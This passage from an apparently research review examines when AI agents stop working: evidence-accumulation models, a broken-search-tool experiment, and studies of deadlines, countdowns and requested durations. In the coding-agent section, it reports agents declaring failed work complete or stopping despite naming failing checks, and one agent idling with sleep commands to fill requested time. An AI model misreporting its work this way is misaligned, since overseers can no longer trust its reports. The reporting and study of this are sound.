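Ackerman also found that low incentives and time pressure made people increasingly willing to settle for less confidence as time went on. A lower constant bound would not readily explain this. With the earlier figures for that model, lowering the bound from 3 to 2 reduces confidence by about nine percentage points at time 3 but only six at time 35. The incentive results therefore favor a standard that falls over time, at least if people's reports of confidence follow the model.

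Under the marginal value theorem, a classic result in ecology, an animal should leave a patch of food when the rate at which it finds food drops to the average it could get elsewhere, including travel time. Confidence and accuracy are not the main concerns in this decision. Jacob Davidson and Ahmed El Hady showed in *Foraging as an evidence accumulation process* (2019) how an animal could follow this rule by accumulating noisy evidence to a bound. Their study was theoretical and included no animal experiments.

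Suppose an animal searching a patch for food keeps a total that rises by 1 each minute, and leaves when the total reaches 10. If every piece of food lowers the total by 3, an animal that finds two pieces leaves after 16 minutes. It stays longer because finding food is evidence that the patch is rich. If the animal knows how many pieces the patch started with, each find means that fewer remain, so it should leave sooner. The animal could also ignore time and leave after a set number of finds. Davidson and El Hady's model can represent all three strategies with different settings of the drift and the bound. The strategies lead to the same decisions in the ideal case but differ when the environment is uncertain.

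As with the dead search tool, the bound in the 16-minute example is constant but can appear to fall. An analyst who counted only the food as evidence would see it drop by 1 each minute. The model is useful for agents because the animal's own actions use up the patch, much as an agent's searches can use up the helpful pages in a source.

### When thinking longer does not help

Research on reasoning has mostly been about people who think too little, but people also persist with problems when they would do better to give up. *The reluctant thinking* (UQAM, 2026), the announcement of a talk at the University of Quebec in Montreal, calls this "labouring in vain". A biased reading of the evidence can cause either error.

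In *Thinking in Vain* (2026), 151 participants judged which of two groups a person most likely belonged to. They knew how large each group was and read a description that fitted a stereotype of one group. The researchers used language models to measure the strength of the stereotypes, so they could vary it separately from the group sizes. Most participants gave far too much weight to the stereotype. A single evidence signal with this bias explained their choices, confidence and response times.

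In an accumulation model, a strong misleading stereotype pushes the total quickly toward the wrong answer, so the person stops early even though thinking more about the group sizes would have helped. When the stereotype and the group sizes favor opposite answers about equally strongly, the total barely moves and the person deliberates for a long time with little benefit. Participants showed this mismatch between thinking time and its potential benefit.

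The formulas for the drift-diffusion model show why a higher bound is a poor remedy. Suppose an agent reads the evidence correctly on 70 per cent of its problems, with a drift of 0.2 toward the right answer. On the other 30 per cent, a bias reverses the drift. The noise is 1 in both cases.

| Bound | Mean steps | Correct with unbiased evidence | Correct with reversed evidence | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
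| 5 | 19 | 88% | 12% | 65% |
| 10 | 48 | 98% | 2% | 69% |
| 15 | 75 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 70% |

Tripling the bound nearly quadruples the number of steps but adds only five percentage points to overall accuracy. On the biased problems, waiting longer makes the agent almost certain to be wrong, because random noise then rarely pushes it to the correct answer. Overall accuracy cannot exceed 70 per cent unless the way the agent interprets the evidence changes.

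*Thinking in Vain* also analyzes earlier reasoning experiments with 2,428 participants. Highly biased people did not correct substantially more errors when they thought longer. This agrees with the model, but in much of this kind of research people chose how long to think, and they may think longer about problems they find harder. An experiment that assigned thinking time at random would better test whether extra time helps.

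### What could carry over to an agent's run

Many of these experiments concern decisions that take a second or two. According to *Sequential sampling models with variable boundaries and non-normal noise*, Ratcliff often advised using the diffusion model only for tasks with average response times below 1.5 seconds, although later work suggests it can also describe slower ones. The paper also predicted that falling bounds would be more likely in difficult tasks, where a person can wait a long time without learning much. An agent's run lasts much longer than these decisions, but its length may matter less than how the evidence arrives.

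In laboratory experiments, the decision-maker usually cannot influence the source of the evidence. Kira (2015) notes that most studies use a single stimulus whose reliability stays the same throughout a decision. An AI agent, however, chooses its next query, and one bad edit can make all later test results worse. We therefore cannot use the shape or speed of a falling bound in monkeys to estimate what an agent's bound should be.

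The way bounds depend on conditions is more likely to carry over to AI agents, because it follows from costs and difficulty as well as from biology. An analyst should expect falling bounds mainly where an agent faces hopeless tasks, rising costs or a deadline, and should fit a constant bound as a serious alternative everywhere else. It is harder to predict how practice would affect an agent. Reinforcement learning exposes an agent to many rewarded attempts, which might train it to give up on unpromising tasks, as practiced monkeys seem to do. It might also train the agent to persist if the rewards never penalized long runs.

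An agent whose harness resends the full conversation is like a participant who can still see all the tokens. If the harness shortens the conversation, the agent is more like the participants who had to remember the tokens, and the order of the evidence could start to affect when it stops. The analogy is imperfect because a language model can overlook text that is still in its conversation.

Some methods from these experiments can be used to study AI agents even if the results don't apply to them. Tasks based on Kalburge and colleagues' approach could show the running total to both the agent and the analyst, so that the analyst can read the bound from each stop. Hanks and colleagues' averaging could also be applied to an agent's hidden states. If a readout of readiness to stop rises from step to step after averaging over runs with favorable and unfavorable evidence, it contains something that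 behaves like urgency. The favorable and unfavorable evidence would need to be equally strong at every step, because otherwise a trend in the evidence would look like an effect of time.

The result about biased evidence needs the fewest assumptions about psychology. Qwen3-4B, which treated five routes to one study almost like five separate studies, would gain false confidence from every further repetition. A higher done bound would make it search longer and could leave it just as wrong. Dependent steps can make this worse if an early mistake determines what the agent looks for next. But they also let an agent, unlike participants watching dots, run a different kind of check, such as executing code it has so far only reread, and that check may not share the bias.

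## Testing whether an agent stops on evidence or on elapsed steps

An agent that answers after six useless searches may be responding to the results, or it may answer at about that point in every run. We can rarely tell which from ordinary logs, because every useless result also uses up a step. Zhang and colleagues designed their experiments with a broken search tool to separate the two explanations. The experiments are the most direct test so far of whether agents accumulate evidence for giving up, and are simple enough to repeat with other agents and tools.

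### Breaking a search tool on a schedule

The questions, including the one in Haiku's run, come from HotpotQA, a public question set. For each question, the agent has eight actions and a library of ten paragraphs. Two of the paragraphs contain the necessary facts, so the researchers know which results are useful.

Zhang and colleagues used six schedules for each question. The tool works throughout, fails throughout (as in Haiku's run, where every result was irrelevant), or fails for the first one, two or three results and then recovers. In the sixth schedule, it works twice and fails from the third result onward. The schedules with a recovery penalize an agent that gives up at the first useless result. The sixth schedule produces runs that are several steps long but contain only a short series of failures, which the test requires. Testing one agent in one condition on 300 questions takes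 1,800 runs.

The scratch-copy question after each result is, "was the LAST observation useful for answering the original question?" The software uses the replies to count consecutive useless results.

The forced-answer rule makes the agent answer when the count reaches five, a threshold the researchers chose using 100 separate questions. Stopping in runs under this rule follows the agent's judgments by design, so these runs provide a reference for what the measurements look like when an agent stops this way.

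### Separating failures from time

Suppose an agent always answers at its sixth action, whatever the results. If its tool fails every time, the agent never answers after four or fewer failures and always answers after five. Its stopping rate rises with the number of failures even though it ignores them.

Zhang and colleagues originally planned to subtract the stopping rate after one or two consecutive failures from the rate after four or five. In tests on simulated agents, an agent that always answered at its sixth action scored +0.50 on this measure, and one that actually counted five useless results scored +0.44.

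They therefore devised a time-matched contrast, which compares two groups of decisions made at the same step. In the first group, the agent has judged every result so far useless. In the second, it has judged the latest result useless but an earlier one useful. The contrast is the probability of answering in the first group minus the probability in the second. It is zero if stopping depends only on the number of elapsed steps, and positive if a longer series of useless results makes stopping more likely.

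The contrast covers decisions after three to six results. It excludes the eighth action, which is the last chance to answer. It also excludes runs in which only the first result was useful, because they hardly differ from an unbroken series of failures. The table shows the calculation with invented counts.

| Results so far | Answered when all were useless | Answered when an earlier one was useful | Difference | Weight |
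|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 of 100 (5%) | 30 of 300 (10%) | −0.05 | 75 |
| 4 | 18 of 90 (20%) | 27 of 90 (30%) | −0.10 | 45 |
| 5 | 24 of 60 (40%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | −0.10 | 15 |
| 6 | 15 of 30 (50%) | 9 of 15 (60%) | −0.10 | 10 |
| All steps pooled | 62 of 280 (22%) | 76 of 425 (18%) | +0.04 | |

Each weight is the product of the two group sizes divided by their sum, which gives most influence to steps where both groups are large. This is the Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard way of combining comparisons from several groups. The contrast is the weighted average of the differences:

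(75 × −0.05 + 45 × −0.10 + 15 × −0.10 + 10 × −0.10) / 145 = −0.07

At any given step, the agent is less likely to answer after an unbroken series of failures. Pooling all the steps makes the agent appear more likely to answer in that case, because these series make up more of the late decisions, when this agent answers more often anyway.

A perfect counter scores 1 only if its threshold is three. A rule that stops at five useless results never stops after three or four and always stops after five, so there is no unbroken series of six to observe. If steps three, four and five have equal weight, the contrast is one third. In the simulations, a counter with a threshold of five scored +0.38, and one with a threshold of seven scored zero because its stops fell outside the comparison. A contrast of zero can therefore mean that the agent ignores the evidence or that its threshold is very high.

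### What the agents did with their judgments

Most agents recognized a dead tool's results as useless 97 to 100 per cent of the time but kept searching. After five such judgments in a row, Qwen2.5-7B went on to answer 3 of 122 questions, Llama-3.1-8B 1 of 282, Qwen3-8B 1 of 292 and Qwen3-32B 19 of 284. These four and Claude Haiku 4.5 were the only agents of the seven that rarely stopped.

The next table gives the time-matched contrast for the four open models with nothing added, with each of five additions to their instructions or conversation, and with the forced-answer rule.

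| | Nothing added | May answer from memory | Budget stated | Rule stated | Price stated | Count shown | Forced-answer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.18 | −0.31 | −0.18 | −0.24 | +0.33 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.02 | −0.19 | −0.10 | +0.09 | −0.17 | −0.14 | +0.37 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.06 | −0.32 | −0.20 | −0.18 | −0.19 | −0.15 | +0.33 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.07 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.08 | +0.09 | not run | +0.33 |

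Every open model has a negative contrast when nothing is added. Under the forced-answer rule, the contrast is +0.33 to +0.37, and +0.40 for Haiku, which is about as high as a threshold of five allows. Because the researchers had defined the contrast after seeing earlier results, they fixed their predictions and then repeated the test on 300 new questions. The contrast was again negative without the rule (−0.03 to −0.09) and positive with it (+0.30 to +0.35).

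A negative contrast does not mean that useless results make an agent keep going. An agent that already holds a useful paragraph has a good reason to answer, and this raises the stopping rate in the comparison group. To separate the two influences, Zhang and colleagues fitted a hazard model to every decision that followed a useless result:

P(answer) = step effect + schedule effect + β × (current run of useless judgments) + γ × (1 if an earlier result was useful, otherwise 0)

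This model adds the evidence terms that the hazard model in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* lacks, but it models the probability of answering directly rather than its log odds. For the three smaller language models (7 to 8 billion parameters), each additional useless judgment changed that probability by −0.02 to −0.01. Under the forced-answer rule, the change was +0.15 to +0.17. An earlier useful result raised the probability by 0.08 for Qwen2.5-7B, which explains part of its negative contrast, and by only about 0.01 for the other two. The estimate of β depends on the 5 to 31 per cent of decisions with an earlier useful result, because in all other runs the count of useless judgments equals the number of results.

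The agents' stated beliefs do not explain why they keep searching either. At 595 decisions, Llama-3.1-8B rated answering immediately as more likely to succeed than continuing, but it answered at only 32 of them. Qwen2.5-7B answered at 267 of 2,443 such decisions.

### Telling the agent more

An agent might keep searching because it hasn't been told it may stop. Zhang and colleagues added a sentence telling the agent it could answer from its own knowledge. Qwen3-8B then answered earlier, but indiscriminately. When the tool would have recovered after three failures, the model answered 55 per cent of questions before seeing a real result.

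When the instructions stated the stopping rule, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B followed it to some extent, with contrasts of +0.09 and +0.08, but the other two models answered early regardless of what they had judged. When each call deducted 0.05 points and a correct answer earned one point, the smaller models mostly answered at the last action. Qwen3-32B appeared to respond to the evidence under this penalty, but its contrast was no longer distinguishable from zero when the researchers compared only runs with the same failure schedule.

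Haiku also received the rule and the price on 200 questions. With the rule in its instructions, it answered on 57 per cent of the questions where the tool did not work, and its stopping depended only weakly on how long the tool had been failing. With the price, it answered on nearly all of those questions regardless of the evidence, and its average success across the six schedules was 66 per cent, compared with 61 per cent under the forced-answer rule. Some of that difference may come from output-format fixes that the earlier runs lacked, but an agent can still score well without stopping on evidence.

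In the most informative addition, the software wrote a running count of useless results into the conversation. The agent no longer had to keep a total itself, but the contrast stayed between −0.14 and −0.24 for the three smaller models.

Models might also avoid stopping because it means giving up on finding the answer. To test this, the researchers offered a second search tool that always worked but was described in the instructions as slower and more expensive. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B usually switched after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched on only 17 per cent of questions by the fourth action, and it answered 5 per cent of them correctly, compared with 50 per cent when the first tool worked. None of the models became noticeably more likely to switch as useless results accumulated.

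### Doubling the budget

Stating the budget of eight actions, with a counter and a warning that unanswered questions count as wrong, made the smaller models answer. Average success with the stated budget was close to that under the forced-answer rule for Llama-3.1-8B (31 against 33 per cent) and Qwen3-8B (46 against 47 per cent), and higher for Qwen2.5-7B. Judged by success rates alone, the two methods seem to produce much the same agent.

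Changing the budget to 16 actions showed the difference. The table covers questions on which the tool failed throughout.

| | Median answering action, budget stated | Tool calls, budget stated | Median answering action, forced-answer rule | Tool calls, forced-answer rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8 → 16 | 6.8 → 13.4 | 2 → 2 | 2.8 → 2.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 → 16 | 7.0 → 14.4 | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.2 |
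| Qwen3-8B | 8 → 16 | 5.8 → 12.0 | 6 → 6 | 5.1 → 5.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6 → 7 | 4.6 → 6.7 | 6 → 6 | 5.0 → 5.0 |

Waiting for the new deadline roughly doubled the smaller models' tool calls without improving success. The answering point did not change under the forced-answer rule. Qwen2.5-7B has a median of 2 under that rule because it often answers after one useless result, before the rule takes effect.

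Qwen3-32B is harder to classify. With its budget stated, its answer rate was 32 percentage points higher after four or five failures than after one or two. The time-matched contrast was zero, so elapsed time could account for the rise, but two influences that cancel out could also produce a zero contrast. In the hazard model, each useless judgment raised Qwen3-32B's probability of answering by 0.04, and an earlier useful result raised it by 0.11. On the new questions, the estimate for useless judgments was zero, so the results only weakly support even a small response to evidence.

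### Larger, reasoning and search-trained agents

Claude Sonnet 5 is a partial exception. Most of its judgments were not saved, so Zhang and colleagues used a cruder measure based on the failure schedules, comparing runs in which the tool failed from the start with runs in which it failed from the third result, at the same step. Sonnet scored +0.12 with no help. The forced-answer rule itself scores only +0.08 to +0.19 on this measure in the open models, so comparing Sonnet's score with the +0.33 in the table above understates it. Still, on 29 of the 65 questions where the forced-answer rule applied, Sonnet ran out of actions when run without help. These figures come from only 100 questions.

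Letting a model reason at length before each action made it stop sooner without making it more selective. When the tool was dead, Qwen3-32B answered 97 per cent of the questions in its reasoning mode, up from 11 per cent without it. But when the tool would have recovered after two failures, the model answered 47 per cent of questions before seeing a real result. Its contrast was +0.01, with a wide interval from −0.18 to +0.17. When the model was also told its budget, the cruder contrast rose to +0.32, though this is based on a small number of late decisions.

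Search-R1 had trained on questions of this kind. When its search tool was not working, it answered from memory after one or two searches on 27 per cent of questions and kept searching to the end on 45 per cent. At a given step, it was no more likely to answer if the tool had been failing for longer. The contrast based on its own judgments is hard to interpret because it judged almost everything useless.

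### How far the conclusion holds

The simulated failures were easy to spot because the paragraphs were about unrelated subjects. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried two harder kinds of failure, in which the tool returned either related paragraphs that did not contain the answer or the right pages with the key sentences removed. The open models still judged most of these results useless. After five such judgments, they stopped and answered on only 2 to 23 per cent of questions, though this was more often than with unrelated paragraphs.

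In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents reported a problem in 91 per cent of trials when a faulty tool returned an explicit error, but in only 59 per cent when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also reported problems in 27 per cent of trials with no fault. An agent that receives a plausible wrong value may continue because it has misread the evidence, and a stopping rule based on the agent's own judgments cannot correct that.

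The simulated schedules also favored stopping. In the main experiment, a tool that failed five times in a row would not recover. The smaller models succeeded 15 to 17 per cent of the time when they answered at that point, and at most 7 per cent when they continued. When the researchers made the tool recover after exactly five failures, the forced-answer rule cut Qwen3-8B's success from 41 to 20 per cent. They accept that anyone using the rule with real tools would need to choose the threshold again.

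Only part of the rule's benefit comes from good timing. The rule raised average success by 3 to 10 percentage points for the four open models and Haiku. As a control, the researchers replaced the judgments with random ones, keeping the proportion of "useless" judgments the same. The random judgments produced about three quarters of the gain for Qwen2.5-7B and about half for Llama-3.1-8B. Making an agent answer before it runs out of actions therefore helps, whatever triggers the answer. The real judgments still did better than the random ones in all three models tested.

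Waiting can also be sensible when calls are free and the agent knows its deadline, as the earlier cost calculation showed. Zhang and colleagues agree that answering at the deadline does not reduce success in that case. They object that the agent uses every call and moves its stopping point whenever the budget changes. The condition that puts a price on calls is a better test of whether waiting is sensible. The smaller models still gave 53 to 86 per cent of their answers on a dead tool at the last action there.

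Most conditions used only open models, and the smaller ones are far behind current systems. Claude Sonnet did better than Claude Haiku, which suggests that ability matters, but neither received the full set of conditions.

### Later tests on stronger models

Chen and colleagues tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on repair tasks in deliberately broken environments. For each fault, they wrote down what an agent would have to see before it could know that it needed outside help. For example, an agent that cannot write to the source folder would have to try an edit and be refused, then either see who owns the folder or fail to change the permissions.

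Agents gathered this evidence in 98.6 per cent of the runs that needed help, after 7.5 steps on average. They then made another 39 tool calls on average, and only 20 per cent of runs ended within ten steps. Kimi K2.5 used up its 80 steps in more than 73 per cent of these runs, while the two versions of GPT-5.6 never did and made only 10 or 11 further calls. GPT-5.6 may therefore stop on evidence, but its runs may also simply be short. Distinguishing the two would require comparing runs with more and less evidence at the same step.

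Zheng and colleagues compared several runs of the same model on the same long engineering task, without planted faults, and asked which run was more likely to stop at a given moment. Their data include Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 on the AutoLab benchmark, and Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 on the FrontierSWE benchmark.

Agents that had gone longer without improving their score were less likely to stop, the opposite of what would be expected if they were accumulating evidence that further work was useless. Each doubling of the time since the last improvement cut the odds of stopping by about 40 per cent on AutoLab and 35 per cent on FrontierSWE. Agents tended to stop just after submitting work, and once the researchers took this into account, the time since the last improvement no longer predicted stopping. The score itself did not predict it either. Similar runs that kept going gained another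 4.8 points out of 100 on AutoLab and 7.2 on FrontierSWE by the deadline.

An agent usually submits its work after deciding it is finished and before stopping, so the submission may result from the decision rather than cause it. The study therefore gives good evidence that the agent does not stop because of a lack of progress, but it does not establish what makes the agent decide it is finished.

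Coding agents' final reports suggest that believing the work is complete matters more than elapsed time in their decisions to stop. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), agents reported the work as complete, without naming any problem, in 52 per cent of failed steps (each step is a whole stage of a project). In another 26 per cent, they named specific failing checks or missing features but stopped anyway, with a median of 66 minutes left. They gave the time budget as a reason in only 3 per cent. Stopping despite evidence of unfinished work is the opposite of Haiku's error, which was to continue despite evidence that searching was useless.

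Agents in long tasks may also fail to notice the evidence. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) found 68 failed runs in which the log contained evidence of the mistake before its effects appeared. Agents acted on that evidence in 7 runs, acknowledged it but carried on unchanged in 19, and never mentioned it in 41. They may have read evidence they didn't mention, but an agent that judges single search results accurately may still read a long log less accurately.

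### Choosing between two peers

An agent can also commit too soon. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?*, Choi, Li and colleagues (2026) had a language model pass each arithmetic question to one of two peers, A or B. A answered correctly 60 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent, but the model was not given these rates. In each of 50 rounds, it received a count of how often it had asked each peer and how often each had been right. Its instructions also included a reminder that a peer with few attempts might deserve another try.

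Over 30 repetitions, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4 and GPT-5 mostly chose the same peer in nearly every round. They settled on it within the first few rounds, and sometimes on the worse one. For comparison, the researchers used a standard algorithm called UCB, which gives each peer a score and picks the higher:

Score = success rate so far + √(log t / n)

Here t is the round and n is the number of times the algorithm has asked that peer. Suppose A gets its first question wrong, and B then gets two right and two wrong. In the sixth round, A scores 0 + √(1.79/1) = 1.34 and B scores 0.5 + √(1.79/4) = 1.17, so the algorithm tries A again, whereas the models often never went back to A.

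When the peers are this similar, an agent can reason well and still end up with the worse one. With 25 questions each, the observed difference in success rates has a standard error of about 14 percentage points, which is larger than the true difference of 10. But Qwen2.5-7B often stayed with A even when A was right only 10 per cent of the time and B 50 per cent, a gap that would have made the evidence against A very strong.

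In a version with success rates of 60 and 40 per cent, Qwen2.5-7B ended up with the worse peer in half the runs. Putting the UCB formula in its instructions reduced this to 23 per cent, and giving it the computed scores reduced it to zero. In the search experiment, by contrast, showing the agent its running count did not make it stop on that count. This may be because UCB scores already indicate which peer to choose, whereas the agent still needs a threshold to decide when a count of useless results is high enough to stop.

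Choosing a peer is not quite a stopping decision, because the model must choose someone in every round. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B behaved similarly in both experiments, tending to leave at once or not at all. With a dead search tool, it answered 34 per cent of the time after one or two failures but only 2 per cent after four or five. Part of that drop may come from differences between questions, since those it could answer from memory would leave the sample early.

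### The part of the model that fails

The search experiments suggest that agents read the evidence correctly, at least when failures are easy to recognize. But the experiments contradict the idea that agents decide to give up based on the accumulated total. This is clearest in the smaller models, which were given a running count and still did not use it to decide when to stop.

A very high bound could produce the same behavior. With 16 actions and nothing added to its instructions, Qwen3-8B answered only 13 of 300 questions when the tool was dead, and Llama-3.1-8B answered 16, so fifteen useless results were usually not enough to make either model answer. In the earlier example of Wald's test, each useless result multiplied the odds that the source was dead by 2.2, so fifteen would give odds of about 137,000 to one. A bound above that level would have no practical effect in runs this long.

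These results do not contradict a done bound. The agents often answered once they had found the right paragraphs, and a single good paragraph can settle a question without any accumulation of evidence. A test of a done bound would need tasks where evidence of success arrives gradually, and it would compare runs at the same step that had seen stronger or weaker signs of progress.

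## Testing how deadlines and urgency cues change stopping

Comparing runs at the same step with different evidence shows whether evidence affects stopping. To test the effect of time, an experimenter can keep the evidence the same and change the time left, or change only what the agent is told about it. If the agent then stops at a different point, time affects stopping independently of the evidence, as a collapsing bound or an urgency signal requires.

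Suppose an analyst pauses the patch-judging agent, whose check is right 60 per cent of the time, copies the conversation and edits only the line that states how many checks remain. The table compares a fixed bound at a lead of four, the collapsing bound derived earlier for this task, and a pure deadline rule that ignores the verdicts and answers when one check is left.

| Lead and checks left | Fixed bound | Collapsing bound | Deadline rule |
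|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of 4, 20 left | Answers | Answers | Continues |
| Lead of 3, 20 left | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Lead of 3, 5 left | Continues | Answers | Continues |
| No lead, 1 left | Continues | Continues | Answers |

With a fixed bound, the edited line does not change when the agent stops. With a collapsing bound, it does when the evidence is moderately strong. Under the deadline rule, stopping depends only on the line. The smaller search agents seemed to follow this rule, since doubling their budget moved their answers from the eighth action to the sixteenth. A good test therefore varies both the evidence and the time.

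An internal urgency signal would grow during a run even if nothing in the conversation mentioned time. If stopping changes only when the prompt contains a countdown or a request to hurry, the agent may just be responding to that text.

### Negotiating against a clock

Accepting an offer is a stopping decision in which the bound is the worst offer the agent will take. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had two copies of a language model negotiate a job offer as manager and candidate. Each copy had a private table of points and an outside option worth 4,500 points. They had to settle seven topics, including salary and vacation, within 240, 300 or 360 seconds, and each message used up time at a speaking rate of 150 words per minute.

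In the control condition, the agents learned the time limit once, at the start. In the other condition, each incoming message also began with the number of seconds left. GPT-5.1-chat-latest, which powered ChatGPT in late 2025, reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations without the countdown and 97 of 300 with it. With the countdown, the deal rate rose from 0 to 8 per cent under the shortest limit, from 1 to 33 per cent under the middle one and from 11 to 56 per cent under the longest.

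The offers were about equally good with and without the countdown. For an equally good offer under the same limit, the countdown multiplied the odds of acceptance by 6.4. An extra 1,000 points for the recipient doubled the odds, so the countdown had about the same effect as an extra 2,650 points. Acceptance therefore depended on both the offer and the time information, which neither a fixed bound nor a pure deadline rule predicts.

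This does not establish that the bound fell during a negotiation. The analysis did not include the time left when each offer arrived, so the countdown could have lowered the bound from the start of the negotiation. The odds of acceptance were also five times higher with the longest time limit than with the shortest, although a shorter deadline should make agents less demanding at any given turn. This may be because longer limits allow more turns and agents accept more often after several turns.

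The same model reached a deal in 98 to 100 per cent of negotiations when the limit was five to nine turns, whereas the control negotiations averaged 6.7 turns and nearly all failed. A lack of bargaining skill therefore cannot explain those failures. But a long message uses no more of a turn limit than a short one, so the two settings differ in more than the unit of time.

In another condition, the researchers replaced the countdown with the same phrase at every turn, "Deadline approaching--act with urgency." Although the phrase didn't include the time left, agents made more deals overall with it than with the countdown. The difference was statistically significant at 360 seconds and with the three limits combined. Because the phrase never changed, it would have lowered the bound throughout rather than making it fall over time. This suggests that part of the agents' difficulty is turning a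 number of seconds into a decision to settle.

Sehgal and colleagues later tested two other explanations for the countdown's effect. Agents might forget the time limit, so one condition repeated it at every turn. They also might never try to track time, so a second condition told them to estimate the elapsed seconds from the number of words exchanged, then choose a strategy. The table gives the percentage of negotiations that ended in a deal. Each batch has its own baselines because the models' results varied between collection periods.

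| | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 1: limit stated once | 40.0 | 2.3 | 19.0 |
| Batch 1: limit repeated | 47.3 | 6.7 | 16.3 |
| Batch 1: countdown | 68.0 | 23.0 | 28.0 |
| Batch 2: limit stated once | 43.3 | 1.7 | 16.3 |
| Batch 2: instruction to estimate time | 55.7 | 35.7 | 14.3 |
| Batch 2: countdown | 70.3 | 23.7 | 35.3 |

Repeating the limit helped two of the models a little. Telling GPT-5.1-chat-latest to estimate the time helped it more than the countdown did, so the model could work out the time but rarely acted on it unprompted. The same instruction did not help GPT-5-mini. When messages no longer used up speaking time, the instruction cut GPT-5-mini's success from 95–98 per cent to 21–60 per cent, depending on the limit.

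The countdown's effect also varied across the ten model configurations in the main comparison and was statistically significant in five. Qwen3-8B without reasoning reached a deal in about 31 per cent of negotiations whether or not it was shown the countdown. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached a deal in either condition, so little can be learned from its results about its sense of time. All of these models date from 2025.

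### Working for a requested time

Newer agents can check a clock, but they differ greatly in how much it affects when they stop. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave three agents 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to programming and research. They prompted the agents to work "for a full" number of minutes or hours. Each agent did every task three times with different requested durations, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. They removed the benchmarks' own limits and set a hidden cutoff at twice the longest requested duration.

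The table also includes two tests of time estimation. In one, agents predicted how long a task would take when nobody requested a duration. In the other, they estimated how long a finished run had taken, after researchers removed timestamps and other explicit time cues from the transcript.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
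| Typical error in following a request | 2.9× | 1.8× | 1.2× |
| Increase in running time when the request is 16 times longer | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |
| Typical error in predicting running time | 2.6× | 3.8× | 2.9× |
| Typical error in estimating a finished run, time cues removed | 2.6× | 5.4× | 2.6× |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task seemed to need. It usually ran over on the shortest requests and stopped early on the longest, where it worked for a median of 0.3 times the requested duration. This is roughly what a fixed done bound predicts. But on open-ended work, such as optimizing a program, Fable's running time followed the request much more closely, which makes sense because extra time is more useful there. The contrast with Astra persisted when the researchers swapped the two agents' harnesses, so it came mainly from the models.

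Astra often finished its work before its run ended, although its stopping times at first suggest that it follows a deadline rule. The researchers read the transcripts of 49 of Astra's on-time runs on tasks that involved using tools. Near the end, Astra was still working productively in 11 runs and rechecking earlier work in 24. In the other 14, it ran a sleep command after it appeared to have finished, so anyone fitting a model to the final step of those runs would mistake waiting for deliberation. For about two thirds of the tasks, each agent's score was the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest.

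These requests are a weak test of urgency because they ask the agent to fill the time and set no penalty for finishing late. Still, they show that agents rely on time cues in the transcript to judge how long a run took. With an ordinary transcript, Sol's estimate of a finished run's length was typically within 7 per cent, but without time cues it was off by a factor of more than five. Most of Sol's and Astra's errors came from short exam questions. On the other tasks, the agents' estimates were off by factors of 1.4 to 2.0.

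Even an agent with a clock may check it too late. Asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, Fable reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock. It then noted that it was pacing itself against the requested time, and answered after 15 minutes.

### Requests to hurry and deadlines that discard answers

A request to hurry can shorten an answer without lowering the standard of evidence. In *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2025) put 2,017 questions to six open models, with and without a sentence such as "I'm in a big hurry right now." The sentence shortened answers by about 11 per cent on common-sense questions, 8 per cent on school mathematics and 6 per cent on hard science questions. Accuracy barely changed on the first two sets and rose for most models on the science questions.

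A lower bound should cause more errors, unless the model was already deliberating for longer than was useful. The models may instead have interpreted "quickly" as "briefly" and left out explanation, which is plausible because reasoning often continues long after the answer has settled.

Their navigation game is closer to a test of growing urgency. A model had to find a hidden bomb on a grid, using a signal that gave the bomb's distance and direction. At every step it saw the time remaining, and its reasoning used up that time, for example 5 seconds per 500 tokens. Llama-3.3-70B and QwQ-32B wrote less per step as time ran down. In a version with a treasure and no time limit, the amount they wrote stayed stable, so getting closer to the target does not explain the change. Qwen2.5-72B, which wrote little from the start, hardly changed. The first two models therefore responded gradually to a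 visible countdown, but this finding is about how much they reasoned before each move, not when they decided to end a run.

In a simulation of laboratory decisions, an agent failed to infer from a schedule that it was time to stop. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) had the agent decide whether to accept a sample, reject it or continue working on it. The prompt gave the duration of each action and a cutoff for starting new work. In the 1,200 decisions of one study, too little time remained for any further work, but the prompt did not say so directly.

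Without reasoning, Claude Haiku 5.5 lost an average of 0.268 points per decision compared with the best choice, on a scale where accepting a good sample earns 1. About 70 per cent of this loss came from asking to continue when it should have accepted the sample. With reasoning, the average loss fell to 0.057. Haiku could therefore use the schedule, but it did so more reliably when it first worked through what the schedule implied.

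Deadlines can also remove the most valuable deliberation. In a separate study, Haiku had to accept or reject each sample, and the researchers replaced any answer that took longer than 2.1 seconds with a rejection. With reasoning enabled, Haiku's late answers were worth about 0.25 points more than rejecting, while its on-time answers were worth only 0.05 more. Nearly all the on-time answers contained no reasoning. In a later comparison with Haiku and Claude Opus 5.5, stating the real deadline in the prompt instead of a 60-second one changed the value of the on-time answers by an estimated 0.02 at most, although the data do not rule out changes of nearly 0.05. The models apparently did little to adapt their deliberation to the deadline.

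### Longer context, shorter reasoning

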